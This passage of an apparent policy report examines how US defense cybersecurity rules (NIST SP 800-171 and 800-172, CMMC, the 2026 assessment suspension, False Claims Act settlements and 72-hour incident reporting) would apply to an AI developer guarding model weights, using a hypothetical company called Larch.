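On 2 May 2024 the Department of Defense issued a class deviation that wrote Revision 2 into the clause, as Crowell & Moring's *“Miss Me with Rev. 3,” Says DoD* (2024) reported. Its stated reason, quoted in Bass, Berry & Sims' *Department of Defense Issues Class Deviation Delaying Application of NIST SP 800-171*, was to give industry time for "a more deliberate transition". The CMMC rule also names Revision 2, so moving to Revision 3 will require formal rulemaking and a new scoring method. A company may adopt Revision 3 early, but according to the department's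 slides it must still satisfy Revision 2. In August 2026 the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement described the department as still using Revision 2, while the civilian agencies were proposing to use Revision 3.

*NIST 800-171*, from ComplianceForge, a company that sells compliance documents, counts 97 requirements in Revision 3, down from 110, but says the number of separate things a company must do has risen from 110 to 297. NIST merged many requirements and added detail. It also left blanks, called organization-defined parameters, for an agency to fill in, such as how many days an account may sit unused before the company disables it.

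Revision 3's most useful addition for protecting weights is a family of requirements on supply chain risk, since a training cluster depends on chips, firmware and open-source software from many suppliers. But Revision 3 is still designed to protect the confidentiality of CUI, and none of its requirements are specific to model weights.

### The enhanced requirements

NIST SP 800-172, first published in February 2021, adds 35 enhanced requirements to the basic list. They are meant to protect CUI connected with critical programs or especially valuable assets from "advanced persistent threats", meaning skilled, well-funded attackers who keep trying for months or years. The Defense Department chose 24 of the 35 for CMMC Level 3, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress.

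Several of the 24 requirements would help Larch a great deal. It would need a security operations centre working around the clock and a response team that could deploy within 24 hours. It would have to search for intruders who had evaded its defences, run penetration tests at least once a year, and isolate important systems. Only equipment that Larch owned or issued could connect. Larch would also have to use cryptography or hardware to verify that essential software had not been altered, and have a plan for managing risks from suppliers.

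The 24 requirements the department chose from SP 800-172 leave out dual authorization, under which two people must approve a sensitive operation. They also leave out enhanced personnel screening and continuous monitoring for suspicious behaviour. Dual authorization is perhaps the most valuable single measure against an employee who wants to steal the weights, but even a company at the highest CMMC level does not have to use it.

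Few AI developers are likely to volunteer for Level 3. They must first earn a perfect Level 2 score, and one respondent to the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement said Level 3 may cost several million dollars for a small number of contracts. Training a leading model costs far more than that, so the lack of contracts is probably the bigger deterrent.

### Whether compliance would protect weights

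In May 2024 the research organisation RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, which lists 38 ways to steal weights. The report is old for this field, but its list is still a convenient test. The table compares some of these attacks with the controls in Revision 2.

| Way of stealing weights | What Revision 2 does about it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen or guessed passwords | Multifactor authentication, limits on failed logins | Stolen tokens from automated jobs |
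| Known software flaws | Regular scanning and timely repair | The days or weeks before a repair |
| Flaws that only the attacker knows | Firewalls and monitoring may limit the damage | The initial break-in |
| Poorly protected extra copies | Inventories, flow rules, protected backups | No limit on the number of copies |
| Bribed or threatened employees | Screening, least privilege, logs | Anyone whose job allows copying |
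| Tampered hardware or software from suppliers | Scans for malicious code | Most of the problem |
| Physical break-ins | Locks, escorts, surveillance | A technician with a legitimate badge |
| Signals that leak from equipment | Almost nothing | Almost everything |

The NIST controls protect best against ordinary attack methods and least against those that require money, patience or insiders. RAND graded attackers on a five-step scale, from amateurs to the most capable states pursuing a top priority. Revision 2 seems roughly adequate against the second step, professional criminals who put moderate effort into a target, and it would frustrate some attackers on the third. This is a judgement, since RAND did not grade the NIST controls, but it is consistent with the department's decision to reserve measures aimed at advanced persistent threats for Level 3.

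Three gaps deserve more explanation.

**Weights in use.** Encryption protects weights on a disk or a cable, but ordinary equipment has to decrypt them to run the model. They then sit unencrypted in memory for as long as the model runs, which on a serving cluster is all the time, and an intruder who takes control of the machine can copy them. Revision 2 has a requirement about shared memory, but its purpose is to stop one user from reading what an earlier user left behind. NIST's discussion expressly excludes covert channels, in which someone manipulates a shared resource to leak information.

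"Confidential computing" is a partial answer. Some recent processors and accelerators can keep data in a protected area designed so that even the machine's administrator cannot read it, and can prove to an outsider that this protection is on. In October 2025, university researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used a cheap device fitted to a server's memory to extract secret keys from protected areas on Intel and AMD processors. With those keys, they could also fake the proof that an Nvidia accelerator was running in its protected mode. The attack needs physical access, which a state might well be able to arrange. Developers are still better off using confidential computing than going without it, but Revision 2 does not require it.

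**Outgoing bandwidth.** Weights are unusually large for secrets, so a defender can slow their theft by limiting outgoing traffic. If Larch capped the traffic leaving its training cluster at 10 megabits per second, a thief would need more than 18 days to send out two terabytes, instead of 27 minutes. Revision 2 does not require such limits, or a rule that two people must authorize access to weights, but Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced that rule and early bandwidth limits when it strengthened security for its Claude Opus 4 model.

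A cap on outgoing data works less well on a serving cluster, which has to send out a lot of text. A service that generated a trillion tokens a day (a token is a word or part of one, say four bytes) would send out four terabytes, twice the size of the model. An intruder who controlled the servers could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. In 2025, Rinberg and colleagues tested a defence that recomputes a sample of answers on trusted machines and checks whether the model would have produced them. In their tests, it slowed this kind of theft by a factor of more than 200. The defence is research, not a standard product, and the 2020 list of controls predates it. Specialised work has since moved well beyond that list, which was written for office and engineering systems in general.

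A foreign intelligence service can buy undisclosed software flaws, tamper with a shipment of equipment, or place an employee at a developer and wait. No checklist reliably stops these methods, and RAND doubted that any developer could withstand the most capable states without years of further work and government help. Anthropic excluded state attackers and sophisticated insiders from the threats its 2025 protections were meant to stop. This weakness is therefore not particular to Revision 2, but complying with Revision 2 does not make a developer safe from China's or Russia's intelligence services.

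Compliance also varies. One company told the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement that consultants and assessors can reach different conclusions about the same system, so companies with the same certification may not have equivalent protection. Two developers with perfect scores could differ a lot in how many people can copy their weights.

### The case for the basics

Most intruders, however, don't need sophisticated methods. In 2021 criminals got into Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel for the US East Coast, with one stolen password to an old remote-access account that lacked multifactor authentication. Revision 2 would have required the second factor. State hackers also prefer easy methods when they work, because a secret software flaw loses its value once someone else discovers it. Forcing them to use such a flaw makes the theft harder and increases their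 chance of getting caught.

Companies may not already implement even the basic controls. According to GAO, the department's inspector general found in 2019 that contractors were not consistently implementing them, well after the deadline. Leading AI developers probably have better security teams than the average parts supplier, but they also have fast-growing computing clusters and researchers who dislike security measures that slow their work. An outside standard gives the security team a requirement to cite when it wants to remove someone's access.

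The other part of the reply is that the contractor must add further measures when it determines that the minimum may not be enough. The definition of adequate security in *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* refers to "information", without limiting it to the government's own. A lawyer could argue that if a covered system holds frontier weights, Larch must consider their value, and that adequate security for such a target includes bandwidth limits and two-person approval.

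That argument is sound within its limits, but it is hard to enforce. Larch makes the determination itself, the clause names no particular measures, and the scoring method deducts no points from a company that decides the minimum is enough. A contracting officer who wants bandwidth limits or two-person approval would do better to write them into the contract.

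## CMMC levels, the suspended rollout and liability for false claims

For most of the safeguarding clause's history, a contractor like Larch decided for itself whether it met the 110 requirements, and nobody outside the company routinely checked. Bidding on a contract with the clause counted as a promise to implement the requirements. From late 2020, the department also wanted a score in its supplier database, but the contractor calculated it.

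Many companies fell short. After the inspector general's critical findings in 2019, a second review in 2022 found all ten of the research contractors it examined in violation, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, an analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS. Ten is a small sample, and auditors don't choose contractors to be representative, but it is hard to attribute ten failures to chance five years after the deadline.

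According to GAO, Congress had by then required the department, through the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2020, to develop a consistent framework for its suppliers' cybersecurity, and CMMC was the result. The first version had five levels. Companies complained about its complexity and the price of outside assessments. Small businesses, roughly three-quarters of the department's suppliers, complained most. In November 2021 the department announced a simpler version with three levels.

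### The three levels

| Level | Information | Requirements | Who assesses | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | FCI | The 15 basic requirements | The company | Every year |
| 2, self-assessment | CUI that is not defense-related | The 110 in NIST SP 800-171 | The company | Every three years |
| 2, third-party assessment | Defense-related CUI | The same 110 | An accredited private firm | Every three years |
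| 3 | CUI tied to critical programs | The 110, plus 24 from NIST SP 800-172 | Government assessors | Every three years |

Levels 1 and 2 only check controls that the FAR clause and the safeguarding clause already required.

The private firms are called C3PAOs (CMMC third-party assessment organizations). A non-profit called the Cyber AB authorizes them under a contract with the department. Each firm must first pass a Level 2 assessment of its own systems by the Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC), the government body that also handles Level 3 assessments. A C3PAO assesses a company by reading its policies and technical records, interviewing staff and testing selected controls.

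The office that needs the product chooses the level. "Defense-related" here means that the CUI is in the defense group of categories in the CUI Registry, which includes controlled technical information. So the office would probably have required a third-party assessment for weights that Larch fine-tuned to diagnose faults in a fighter's engine, if those weights are controlled technical information. It would probably have required a self-assessment for weights tuned on personnel files.

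The criteria for Level 3 fit AI fairly well. In a January 2025 memo, the department told program offices to consider Level 3 for CUI associated with a breakthrough or advanced technology, large amounts of CUI gathered in one system, and systems whose compromise would create weaknesses across the department. An office could reasonably apply any of these criteria to a model fine-tuned on many units' sensitive records and then used throughout the military. The memo was guidance, however, and offices kept their discretion over whether to require Level 3.

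### Affirmations and conditional status

After each assessment, a senior company official must sign an affirmation that the company has implemented the applicable requirements on every system within the assessment's scope and will maintain them. This ties a named person to a statement that previously came from the company in general. At Levels 2 and 3, the official must repeat the affirmation every year between assessments. If the official misses a year, the assessment lapses, according to the Department of War's *About CMMC*.

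At Level 1 a company must meet all 15 requirements to get a status. At Level 2 it can get a conditional status while it fixes a few remaining gaps, under section 170.21 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations:

- Its score is at least 88 out of 110.
- Each open gap is worth only one point. The single exception is encryption that works but that no laboratory has validated, which costs three.
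- The gaps do not include the system security plan or certain basics, such as escorting visitors and keeping records of who enters.

The company then has 180 days to close the gaps. It can win contracts in the meantime, but if it misses the deadline, its conditional status expires and it becomes ineligible for new awards that require that level for that system.

Larch's enclave, with the seven gaps described earlier, scored 89 but still failed because some of those gaps may not stay open. If Larch brings removable drives under control, starts connecting events across its logs, finishes the screening and extends multifactor authentication to everyone, its score rises to 105. The remaining gaps are unvalidated encryption, undefined flow rules and an untested incident plan. All three may stay open for the 180 days, so Larch now qualifies. The limit on which gaps may stay open is usually stricter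 than the 88-point minimum, so the minimum rarely determines the result by itself.

A conditional status could matter for model weights because a company with one may hold CUI for up to six months without having defined where it is allowed to go.

### The four phases and the suspension

The department planned to introduce all this over three years:

| Phase | Start date | What it was to add | Position in 2026 |
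|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 November 2025 | Self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2 | In force |
| 2 | 10 November 2026 | Third-party assessments at Level 2 | Suspended |
| 3 | 10 November 2027 | Government assessments at Level 3 | Suspended |
| 4 | 10 November 2028 | CMMC in all covered solicitations, contracts and option periods | Suspended |

On 13 July 2026, four months before Phase 2 was due to start, the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, signed a memo suspending it. McGuireWoods' *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026) describes all later milestones as suspended too, but the instructions for contracting officers, as revised in July, still contained the November 2028 date.

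Some program offices had begun asking for third-party assessments before Phase 2 required them. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026), the memo also required contracting officers to remove both third-party and Level 3 requirements from current solicitations and existing contracts, amending the solicitations "as soon as practicable".

The department kept the self-assessments, the affirmations and all of the safeguarding clause. It also said it would carry out "select government-led assessments", but did not say how many there would be or whom it would assess.

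BDO's *CMMC Phase II Rollout Suspension* points out that the rule establishing CMMC, Part 170 of title 32, remains in place despite the suspension. Anyone who reads only the printed rule will find four phases and wrongly conclude that the second began in November 2026.

The order also binds only the government's buyers, so a large contractor can still require a subcontractor to get a third-party assessment. According to CSIS, prime contractors had increasingly demanded Level 2 from small subcontractors whose work did not involve CUI, in case it did later. An AI developer that supplies a model to one of these companies could face stricter requirements from its customer than from the Pentagon.

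Larch could still hire an assessment firm voluntarily, and a third-party status would satisfy a contract that asks only for a self-assessment.

### The task force and what came of it

On the same day, the department set up a CMMC Reform Task Force and gave it 60 days to review the programme and report back. It also published a request for information asking companies what compliance cost them and which NIST controls reduced risk.

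The task force first met on 16 July. Harper reported that by 9 September Davies had counted over 1,100 responses, totalling more than 10,000 pages, and said that people, not AI, were reading them. More than half of the respondents favoured the pause and some degree of reform. This is weak evidence that either is good policy, because companies that have to pay for assessments had an obvious reason to respond.

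Davies also gave two reasons for reform that had little to do with cost. An assessment checks a company at one point in time, while attacks continue, and CMMC protects data, so it did nothing to keep a factory's production line running through an attack. The first reason applies fairly well to AI developers, because a training cluster can change more in three months than a machine shop's network does in three years. But more frequent checks would address that problem better than having no outside check.

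The 60 days ended in mid-September. Secureframe's *News Updates 2026* (2026) had predicted a report in late September or early October, though Davies gave no new date.

A set of options emerged in October. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, a post by a security company, relays two Federal News Network articles based partly on internal summaries of 997 responses, 509 of them from defense suppliers. (It is unclear why this total differs from 1,100.) The short-term options were more consistent guidance for assessors, better marking of CUI and a clearer explanation of which systems need protection. For the longer term, the task force raised giving credit for work done under other security frameworks, changing the deadlines for fixing gaps and moving to Revision 3 of the NIST list. It also discussed restarting Phase 2 in a narrower form.

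The department had approved none of these by the end of October. It is unconfirmed whether it has approved any since, and its CMMC page still describes the programme as paused in Phase 1.

Of the options, a narrower restart would matter most to AI developers, but its effect would depend on how the department narrows the program. If it exempts small companies, the leading developers would still be covered. They probably wouldn't be if it exempts companies new to defense work or keeps outside assessments only for traditional weapons programs.

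### The argument over the pause

The department says it suspended the rollout because of cost, a shortage of assessors and suppliers leaving. *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks* (Ramish and Prince, 2026) quotes Davies's memo, which called the current programme "structurally incompatible" with the need to expand the defense industry quickly. In the Department of War's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026), Michael Duffey, the under secretary in charge of purchasing, said the rules were locking out start-ups and small manufacturers.

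The cost figures need some untangling, because people quote very different numbers:

| Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| About $31,000 | The assessment firm's fee, for a small company at Level 2 |
| About $102,000 | That fee plus the company's own preparation and its first affirmation |
| About $105,000 | The same, plus two more annual affirmations |
| About $118,000 | The three-year total for a larger company |
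| About $594,000 | The Small Business Administration's estimate of what total costs can reach |

All but the last are the department's own estimates. They exclude the cost of implementing the controls because, the department reasons, contractors handling CUI have had to do that since 2017.

The $594,000 figure is the least relevant to this decision, because most of the difference between it and the others is apparently the cost of meeting the security requirements themselves, which the department did not suspend. Companies also still have to do a self-assessment, which the department estimates costs a small company about $37,000 over three years. By the department's figures, the pause therefore saves a small company about $67,000 every three years. That is a significant amount for a machine shop with 20 employees, but much less than people debating the pause have suggested.

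The responses seem to support this. According to Hive Systems, respondents frequently complained about software licences, specialised systems, documentation and not knowing which information needed protection, though some mentioned the price of third-party assessments.

The shortage of assessors is the department's better argument. GAO reports that by December 2025 the Cyber AB had authorized 92 firms, and there were 633 certified assessors, 290 of them qualified to lead an assessment. The department's 2024 rule projected that about 76,600 companies would eventually need a third-party assessment every three years. That is roughly 25,500 assessments a year, or 88 for each lead assessor, which means finishing one about every three working days. Demand would have built up over several years, and more firms were awaiting authorization, but it is still hard to see how the rollout could have gone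 smoothly in November 2026. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) reported in May that experts said the programme needed thousands of assessors.

GAO had warned about this in March. Department officials said they could waive the assessments if shortages caused problems, and GAO answered that frequent waivers would defeat the purpose of the programme. It recommended that the department document such outside risks and plan for them, and the department agreed. Four months later the department suspended the assessments altogether, which had much the same effect as waiving them for every contractor.

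The evidence that suppliers were leaving is the weakest of the three, consisting mostly of officials' statements and complaints from small businesses. The statistics don't distinguish suppliers that leave because they cannot afford an assessment from those that leave because they never had the controls, though the pause prevents only the loss of the first group.

On the other side, The Cyber AB told the department that self-assessment had been tried and had failed. Katie Arrington, a former Defense Department chief information officer who helped create CMMC, wrote in August that this was no time to loosen the standard (*CMMC Works. Now let’s sharpen it*). Both have a stake in the programme, since The Cyber AB exists to run the market for assessments and Arrington was defending her own work. But the record of self-assessment supports their view, and the inspector general had no such stake.

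Redspin, an assessment firm, welcomed the pause in its response, *Reforming CMMC RFI*, and agreed that the existing model could not serve the more than 100,000 companies that Redspin says need certification. It wanted assessors to spend less time on paperwork and more on whether the controls work, but it also wanted to keep independent verification.

Nobody has shown whether companies with third-party certificates suffer fewer thefts than companies that assess themselves, and in July 2026 the programme was still too new for anyone to find out. The case for outside assessment therefore has to rest on the narrower claim that it catches false or careless scores. That claim is well supported, and it would have justified keeping the assessments for companies that could afford them while the supply of assessors grew.

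### Whether the cost argument applies to a large AI developer

The cost of an assessment is small for these developers. At $118,000 over three years, it is about 0.06 per cent of the $200 million ceiling on each of the 2025 prototype agreements. It is six per cent of the $2 million that the department obligated to each developer at the start, but these companies spend far more than the cost of an assessment on a single day of computing.

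The department's cost estimate may be too low for AI developers, because it assumes a fairly ordinary network. An assessor who has never seen a cluster of accelerators will take longer, and the developer's own engineers are expensive. But even ten times the estimate would be a small cost.

Yet large AI developers are among the companies the reform is meant to help. According to the SBA Office of Advocacy (2026), the stated aim of the request for information is to reduce burdens on "small, medium, and non-traditional companies". Most AI developers count as non-traditional under purchasing law, regardless of their wealth. The suspension applied equally to a 20-person machine shop and a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

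A better argument for sparing them concerns time. The assessor shortage affects everyone, and even a rich company that pays to go to the front of the queue may wait months. If the department wants a new model on its networks this quarter, an assessment that takes until next year is a serious obstacle. An enclave also takes time to build. A developer that regards defense as a small part of its business might decide that no contract price justifies the disruption to its researchers.

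That argument would support a temporary exception for a particular urgent purchase, which the waiver process already allowed. It is a weaker reason to drop outside assessment for AI developers generally, because foreign intelligence services would very much like to see what the department sends them.

The pause probably did little harm to the security of model weights. A third-party assessor would have examined Larch's enclave and office network and confirmed that the training cluster was separate, but would not have tested the cluster's defences. The loss is greatest for fine-tuned weights, which sit inside the enclave, and for companies whose claim of separation an outside assessor would have rejected.

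### CMMC status claims by AI developers

It is unconfirmed whether Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI publicly claims a CMMC status for any of its systems. Assessment results go into department databases that the public cannot search, so outsiders learn a company's status only if the company announces it.

CMMC applies to other transaction agreements only if the parties negotiate it, so the 2025 prototype agreements may never have required a CMMC status. A developer's silence about its status therefore wouldn't show that it failed to meet a requirement.

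If an AI developer announces a CMMC status, it will cover only the systems within one assessment's scope. "We are CMMC Level 2" could describe a subsidiary's office network and exclude every machine that has ever held a model. It also matters whether an outside firm did the assessment. A product that "supports CMMC compliance" may have no CMMC status. The phrase usually means that customers can use the product without failing their own assessments, typically because the service has a FedRAMP authorization. Google Cloud's defense authorizations, for instance, are approvals of cloud services and do not give Google a CMMC status.

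### The False Claims Act

With outside assessments suspended, the main check on companies' statements about their own compliance is the False Claims Act, which Congress passed in 1863 to punish suppliers who cheated the Union army. A company is liable if it knowingly submits a false claim for federal money or knowingly makes a false statement material to one. It owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim that ranged from about $14,000 to $28,600 in 2025. These penalties can add up because a large contract can involve hundreds of invoices.

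A company acts "knowingly" if it lies, avoids finding out the truth, or recklessly disregards it. Honest mistakes and ordinary carelessness do not count.

A private person can bring the case on the government's behalf and keep a share of the proceeds, usually 15 to 25 per cent if the Justice Department takes the case over. Most cybersecurity cases start this way, because hardly anyone outside a company can tell that its score is wrong. (In 2024 a federal judge in Florida held these whistleblower provisions unconstitutional, and the case went to appeal. If that view prevailed nationally, the Justice Department would have to find the cases itself.)

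The Justice Department launched a Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative in October 2021 to use the act against contractors with poor security. These are the main settlements involving defense work that it had announced by the end of 2025:

| Company | Date | Payment | Allegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerojet Rocketdyne | July 2022 | $9 million | Misrepresented its compliance with cybersecurity requirements |
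| Pennsylvania State University | October 2024 | $1.25 million | Did not implement required controls or plans to fix gaps |
| MORSECORP | March 2025 | $4.6 million | Missing controls and a false score |
| Raytheon and Nightwing | May 2025 | $8.4 million | An internal system without the required controls |
| Aero Turbine and its owner, Gallant Capital | July 2025 | $1.75 million | Missing controls, and sensitive files given to a company in Egypt |
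| Georgia Tech Research Corporation | September 2025 | $875,000 | Missing controls and a false score |
| Swiss Automation | December 2025 | About $421,000 | Poor protection for drawings of parts |

All of these are settlements of allegations, and no court found the companies liable.

The MORSECORP case is the best evidence for what the Cyber AB says about self-assessment. The company, a Massachusetts engineering firm whose business includes military AI, reported a near-perfect score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant it had hired told it that the real score was −142, on a scale that goes down to −203. MORSECORP did not correct the score until June 2023, three months after it received a government subpoena. It had also used an outside company to host its email without ensuring that the host met the FedRAMP Moderate standard. The whistleblower received $851,000.

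The delay in correcting the score greatly weakened MORSECORP's defense. The wrong score in 2021 might have been an honest mistake, but after the consultant's report the company could no longer say it didn't know.

In the Raytheon case, the government alleged that between 2015 and 2021 a Raytheon unit used an internal development system that lacked the required controls, and had no security plan for it, while working on 29 defense contracts and subcontracts. Engineers built and tested software on the system, which makes it closer to an AI developer's research cluster than an ordinary office network is. A former director of engineering brought the case and received about $1.5 million. Nightwing bought the business in 2024, after the conduct had ended, and still had to join the settlement. A company that buys an AI developer should therefore expect to take on liability for the developer's past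 affirmations.

A central question in the Georgia Tech case was which system a score described. The allegations concerned a laboratory doing cyber research for the Air Force and DARPA, the department's advanced research agency. The laboratory had no security plan until February 2020 and did not run antivirus software until December 2021. In December 2020 the university nevertheless gave the department a score of 98 for its whole campus. According to the government, no campus-wide system existed, and the score did not describe any system that would handle the contract's sensitive information. The university argued that the work was fundamental research and so outside the rules, but it settled before a court decided the point.

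An AI developer could easily repeat that mistake. Larch might build an enclave, assess it honestly at 110 and affirm the result. If its engineers then find the enclave slow and fine-tune on the main cluster instead, the affirmation describes a system they aren't using for the work.

### How far the act would reach an AI developer

Whether weights are covered defense information is debatable, which makes liability under the act harder to establish than it would be for a plain breach. Suppose Larch concludes that its commercial base weights are not covered, leaves the training cluster out of its assessment, and a court later disagrees. Larch has broken its contract, but it is liable under the act only if it acted knowingly. The Supreme Court held in *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023) that knowledge depends on what the company actually believed. A memo written at the time to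 explain Larch's reading, or a contracting officer's written answer, would be a strong defence.

The same decision could also work against Larch on fine-tuned weights. If its lawyers had written privately that the weights probably were covered, and Larch put the weights on the cluster anyway and signed its affirmation, a plausible argument thought up after the lawsuit began would not protect it.

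The government must also show that the falsehood was material, meaning roughly that it could have affected the decision to pay. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court called this standard demanding and said that if the government pays a claim in full despite actually knowing of a violation, that is very strong evidence that the violation was not material. The suspension of outside assessments is poor evidence that the department cares little about the controls, though defense lawyers may now cite it. The department kept every control in force, and Davies called strong cybersecurity "nonnegotiable" at the same event where the suspension was announced. Defense lawyers would have a better argument if officials learned that a particular developer fell short and kept paying because they wanted its model.

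Ramish and Prince think the suspension may raise companies' legal risk, because the government will look harder at what companies say about themselves. McGuireWoods regards the risk as unchanged. Some companies' practical risk may also fall. MORSECORP got into trouble because an outsider wrote down its true score, and companies that no longer hire an outsider will have fewer such documents. Deliberately avoiding the truth still legally counts as knowledge, but it is harder to prove than knowledge documented in a consultant's report.

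The False Claims Act is also harder to enforce when a contract lacks the CMMC clause. A company with a CMMC status has signed an express statement that others can check against its actual security practices. If the contract contains only the safeguarding clause, the company may not have submitted a score or an affirmation, and the government has to argue that the company implied compliance by sending an invoice. Courts accept that theory in some circumstances, but the case is harder to win. The act also applies to other transaction agreements, because it covers requests for federal money of any kind, but if an agreement has no security terms, the company may have made no false claim about security.

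Settlements of this size are a weak deterrent for the largest companies. RTX, Raytheon's parent, had sales of about $80 billion in 2024, so its share of an $8.4 million settlement was less than an hour's revenue. A payment of that size would also matter little to a leading AI developer. Losing its defense work would matter more, and the government can bar a dishonest contractor from new contracts. The official who signed the affirmation could also be prosecuted for a knowing lie. Whistleblower rewards may tempt AI engineers less than engineers elsewhere, because some AI engineers hold shares worth more than any of the awards above, though others might report a false affirmation without a reward.

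The act punishes false statements whether or not anything is stolen, and a theft alone does not make a contractor liable. Hive Systems' *Update on the CMMC Pause* makes this point about the MORSECORP and Georgia Tech settlements. If spies copied Larch's base weights from a cluster that Larch had correctly left out of its assessment, Larch would have made no false claim, however weak the cluster's defences were. That would change if Larch had assured the department in its proposal that all its systems met NIST SP 800-171, or if investigators found the fine-tuned weights on the same disks.

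## The duty to report cyber incidents within 72 hours

A contractor can meet all 110 requirements, describe its security honestly, and still suffer a break-in. The safeguarding clause then obliges it to investigate, tell the department within 72 hours of discovering the incident, and keep the evidence. (Under an other transaction agreement, these duties probably bind a developer only if the agreement includes them.)

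The department widened the duty to its present scope in August 2015. According to GAO's November 2022 audit, *DOD Cybersecurity*, the earlier clause covered only incidents affecting controlled technical information. The interim rule that replaced that clause, the Defense Acquisition Regulations System's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2015), extended reporting to incidents with an "actual or potentially adverse effect" on a contractor's covered systems. The Department of War's July 2026 revision did not change the reporting paragraphs, (c) to (g).

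### What counts as a cyber incident

*Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* defines a cyber incident as "actions taken through the use of computer networks" that result in a compromise or in an actual or potentially adverse effect on an information system or the information in it.

A compromise also has two forms:

- someone discloses information to unauthorized people
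- someone violates a system's security policy, and unauthorized disclosure, modification, destruction, loss or copying of information "may have occurred"

These definitions are very wide. They cover possible losses and potential effects, so the company doesn't need proof that anyone took anything. They also cover accidents. If a Larch engineer emails a sensitive maintenance record to the wrong address, that is a compromise. A software bug that shows one military user's conversation with the model to somebody without authority to see it is probably a compromise too.

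The definition's main limit is that it covers only actions taken through computer networks. Physically stealing a server therefore falls outside it, even if the server is full of CUI. The case is harder when an employee downloads files from a shared server and carries them out on a drive, but the download probably qualifies.

The department doesn't seem to want a report of every fraudulent email and every automated probe of a firewall, though "potentially adverse" could literally cover them all. A large company sees thousands of those a day. The department's Cyber Crime Center (DC3) receives the reports, and DC3's *DoD-Defense Industrial Base Collaborative Information Sharing Environment (DCISE)* lists phishing messages, reconnaissance and attempts to exploit flaws among the things companies may report voluntarily. That list isn't a legal interpretation of the clause, but it supports the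 reading that companies don't have to report an attack their firewall blocks.

### What triggers the duty

An incident must be reported only if it affects at least one of three things:

- a covered contractor information system
- the covered defense information in that system
- the contractor's ability to provide operationally critical support that the contract identifies

The first trigger is the broadest because it doesn't depend on what happened to the department's information. If an intruder installs a program on Larch's office file server to mine cryptocurrency and never opens a document, Larch still has to report the intrusion because it affected a server that holds CUI. The second trigger adds little, since an incident that affects the information will nearly always affect the system too.

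The third can apply even if no covered defense information is at risk. It has its own statutory basis, section 391 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Reporting on cyber incidents with respect to networks and information systems* (2021). If the department had designated Larch's model as critical for scheduling military cargo flights in a contingency, an attack that only took the model offline would require a report.

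### When the 72 hours begin

The clause requires the company to "rapidly report", which it defines as "within 72 hours of discovery of any cyber incident." The period starts at discovery, so a company that finds an intruder months after the break-in can still report on time. The 72 hours include nights, weekends and holidays.

The clause doesn't define "discovery", and companies have interpreted the term differently. DC3 officials told GAO that some start counting the 72 hours when an internal review confirms the incident, which can delay the report by several weeks.

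That reading is hard to reconcile with paragraph (c), which requires a contractor to carry out its review when it "discovers" an incident. The review comes after discovery, so the 72 hours cannot start when the review ends. But an unread alert isn't a discovery, and most alerts are false alarms, so a company must be allowed some checking before the 72 hours start. The most sensible reading is that discovery happens when the people responsible for security have good reason to believe that an incident has affected a covered system, even if they don't yet know what the intruder did.

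In 2020, Russia's foreign intelligence service hid malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' widely used network management software. According to DC3 officials, several defense companies found the code on their systems but did not report it, because they had not seen it run or seen any data leave. If those systems held covered defense information, the companies were probably wrong not to report it, since a backdoor for a foreign intelligence service is a potentially adverse effect even if no one has used it.

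### From the first review to the damage assessment

Paragraph (c) first requires Larch to look for evidence that someone compromised covered defense information, and to identify the computers, servers, data and user accounts involved. Larch must examine the covered systems in the incident and any other systems on its networks that the intruder may have accessed. If the intruder could have moved from the office network to the training cluster, Larch has to examine the cluster too, although the department's security requirements don't apply there. The review is meant to find compromised covered defense information, so Larch doesn't have to list everything the intruder took.

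Larch reports through the department's DIBNet website. To use it, the company needs a "medium assurance certificate", a digital identity credential that two approved vendors sell. It makes sense to buy one before an incident, though DC3 has a 24-hour hotline for companies without one.

DC3 lists 21 items for the report, including the contracts affected, the date of discovery, the method of attack, the military programs involved and the effect on covered defense information. It asks companies to provide as much of this as they can obtain within 72 hours and to file a follow-on report when they learn more, so "unknown" is an acceptable early answer.

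A subcontractor reports an incident directly to the department and has to give the contractor above it only the incident number that the department assigns. This helps a developer whose prime contractor also sells a competing model, because the developer doesn't have to share the details of the incident with it.

Under paragraph (d), if Larch finds and isolates malicious software, it must send a copy to DC3, which has a secure upload site. It must not send the software to the contracting officer, and DC3 warns companies not to email it to anyone.

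Paragraph (e) requires Larch to preserve images of all known affected systems, along with relevant monitoring data and recorded network traffic, for at least 90 days after it submits the report. An image is a complete copy of a machine's storage that investigators can study later. Once Larch has made the images, it can wipe the machines and use them again.

This might mean copying a few laptops and a server for an ordinary supplier, but an AI developer could have far more to copy. If an intruder reached 500 servers with 30 terabytes of storage each, the images would take up 15 petabytes. The clause makes no exception for size, so Larch needs to know in advance where it would store them. The images would also contain any CUI on the original machines, and Larch would have to protect them accordingly.

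Paragraph (f) gives the department access, on request, to further information or equipment needed for forensic analysis. Under paragraph (g), if the department decides to assess the damage, the contracting officer will ask for the material Larch preserved. The Department of War's procedures require the contracting officer to request media or access in writing. They also require a check, before any damage assessment, that the contracts named in the report contain the safeguarding clause. If one doesn't, the department may have to treat the company's help as a change to the contract, which could entitle the company to extra payment.

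### Whether reporting exposes a company to blame

Under the department's rules, contracting officers must not treat a report, by itself, as evidence that the company failed to provide adequate security. They must consult the department's cybersecurity staff before judging compliance.

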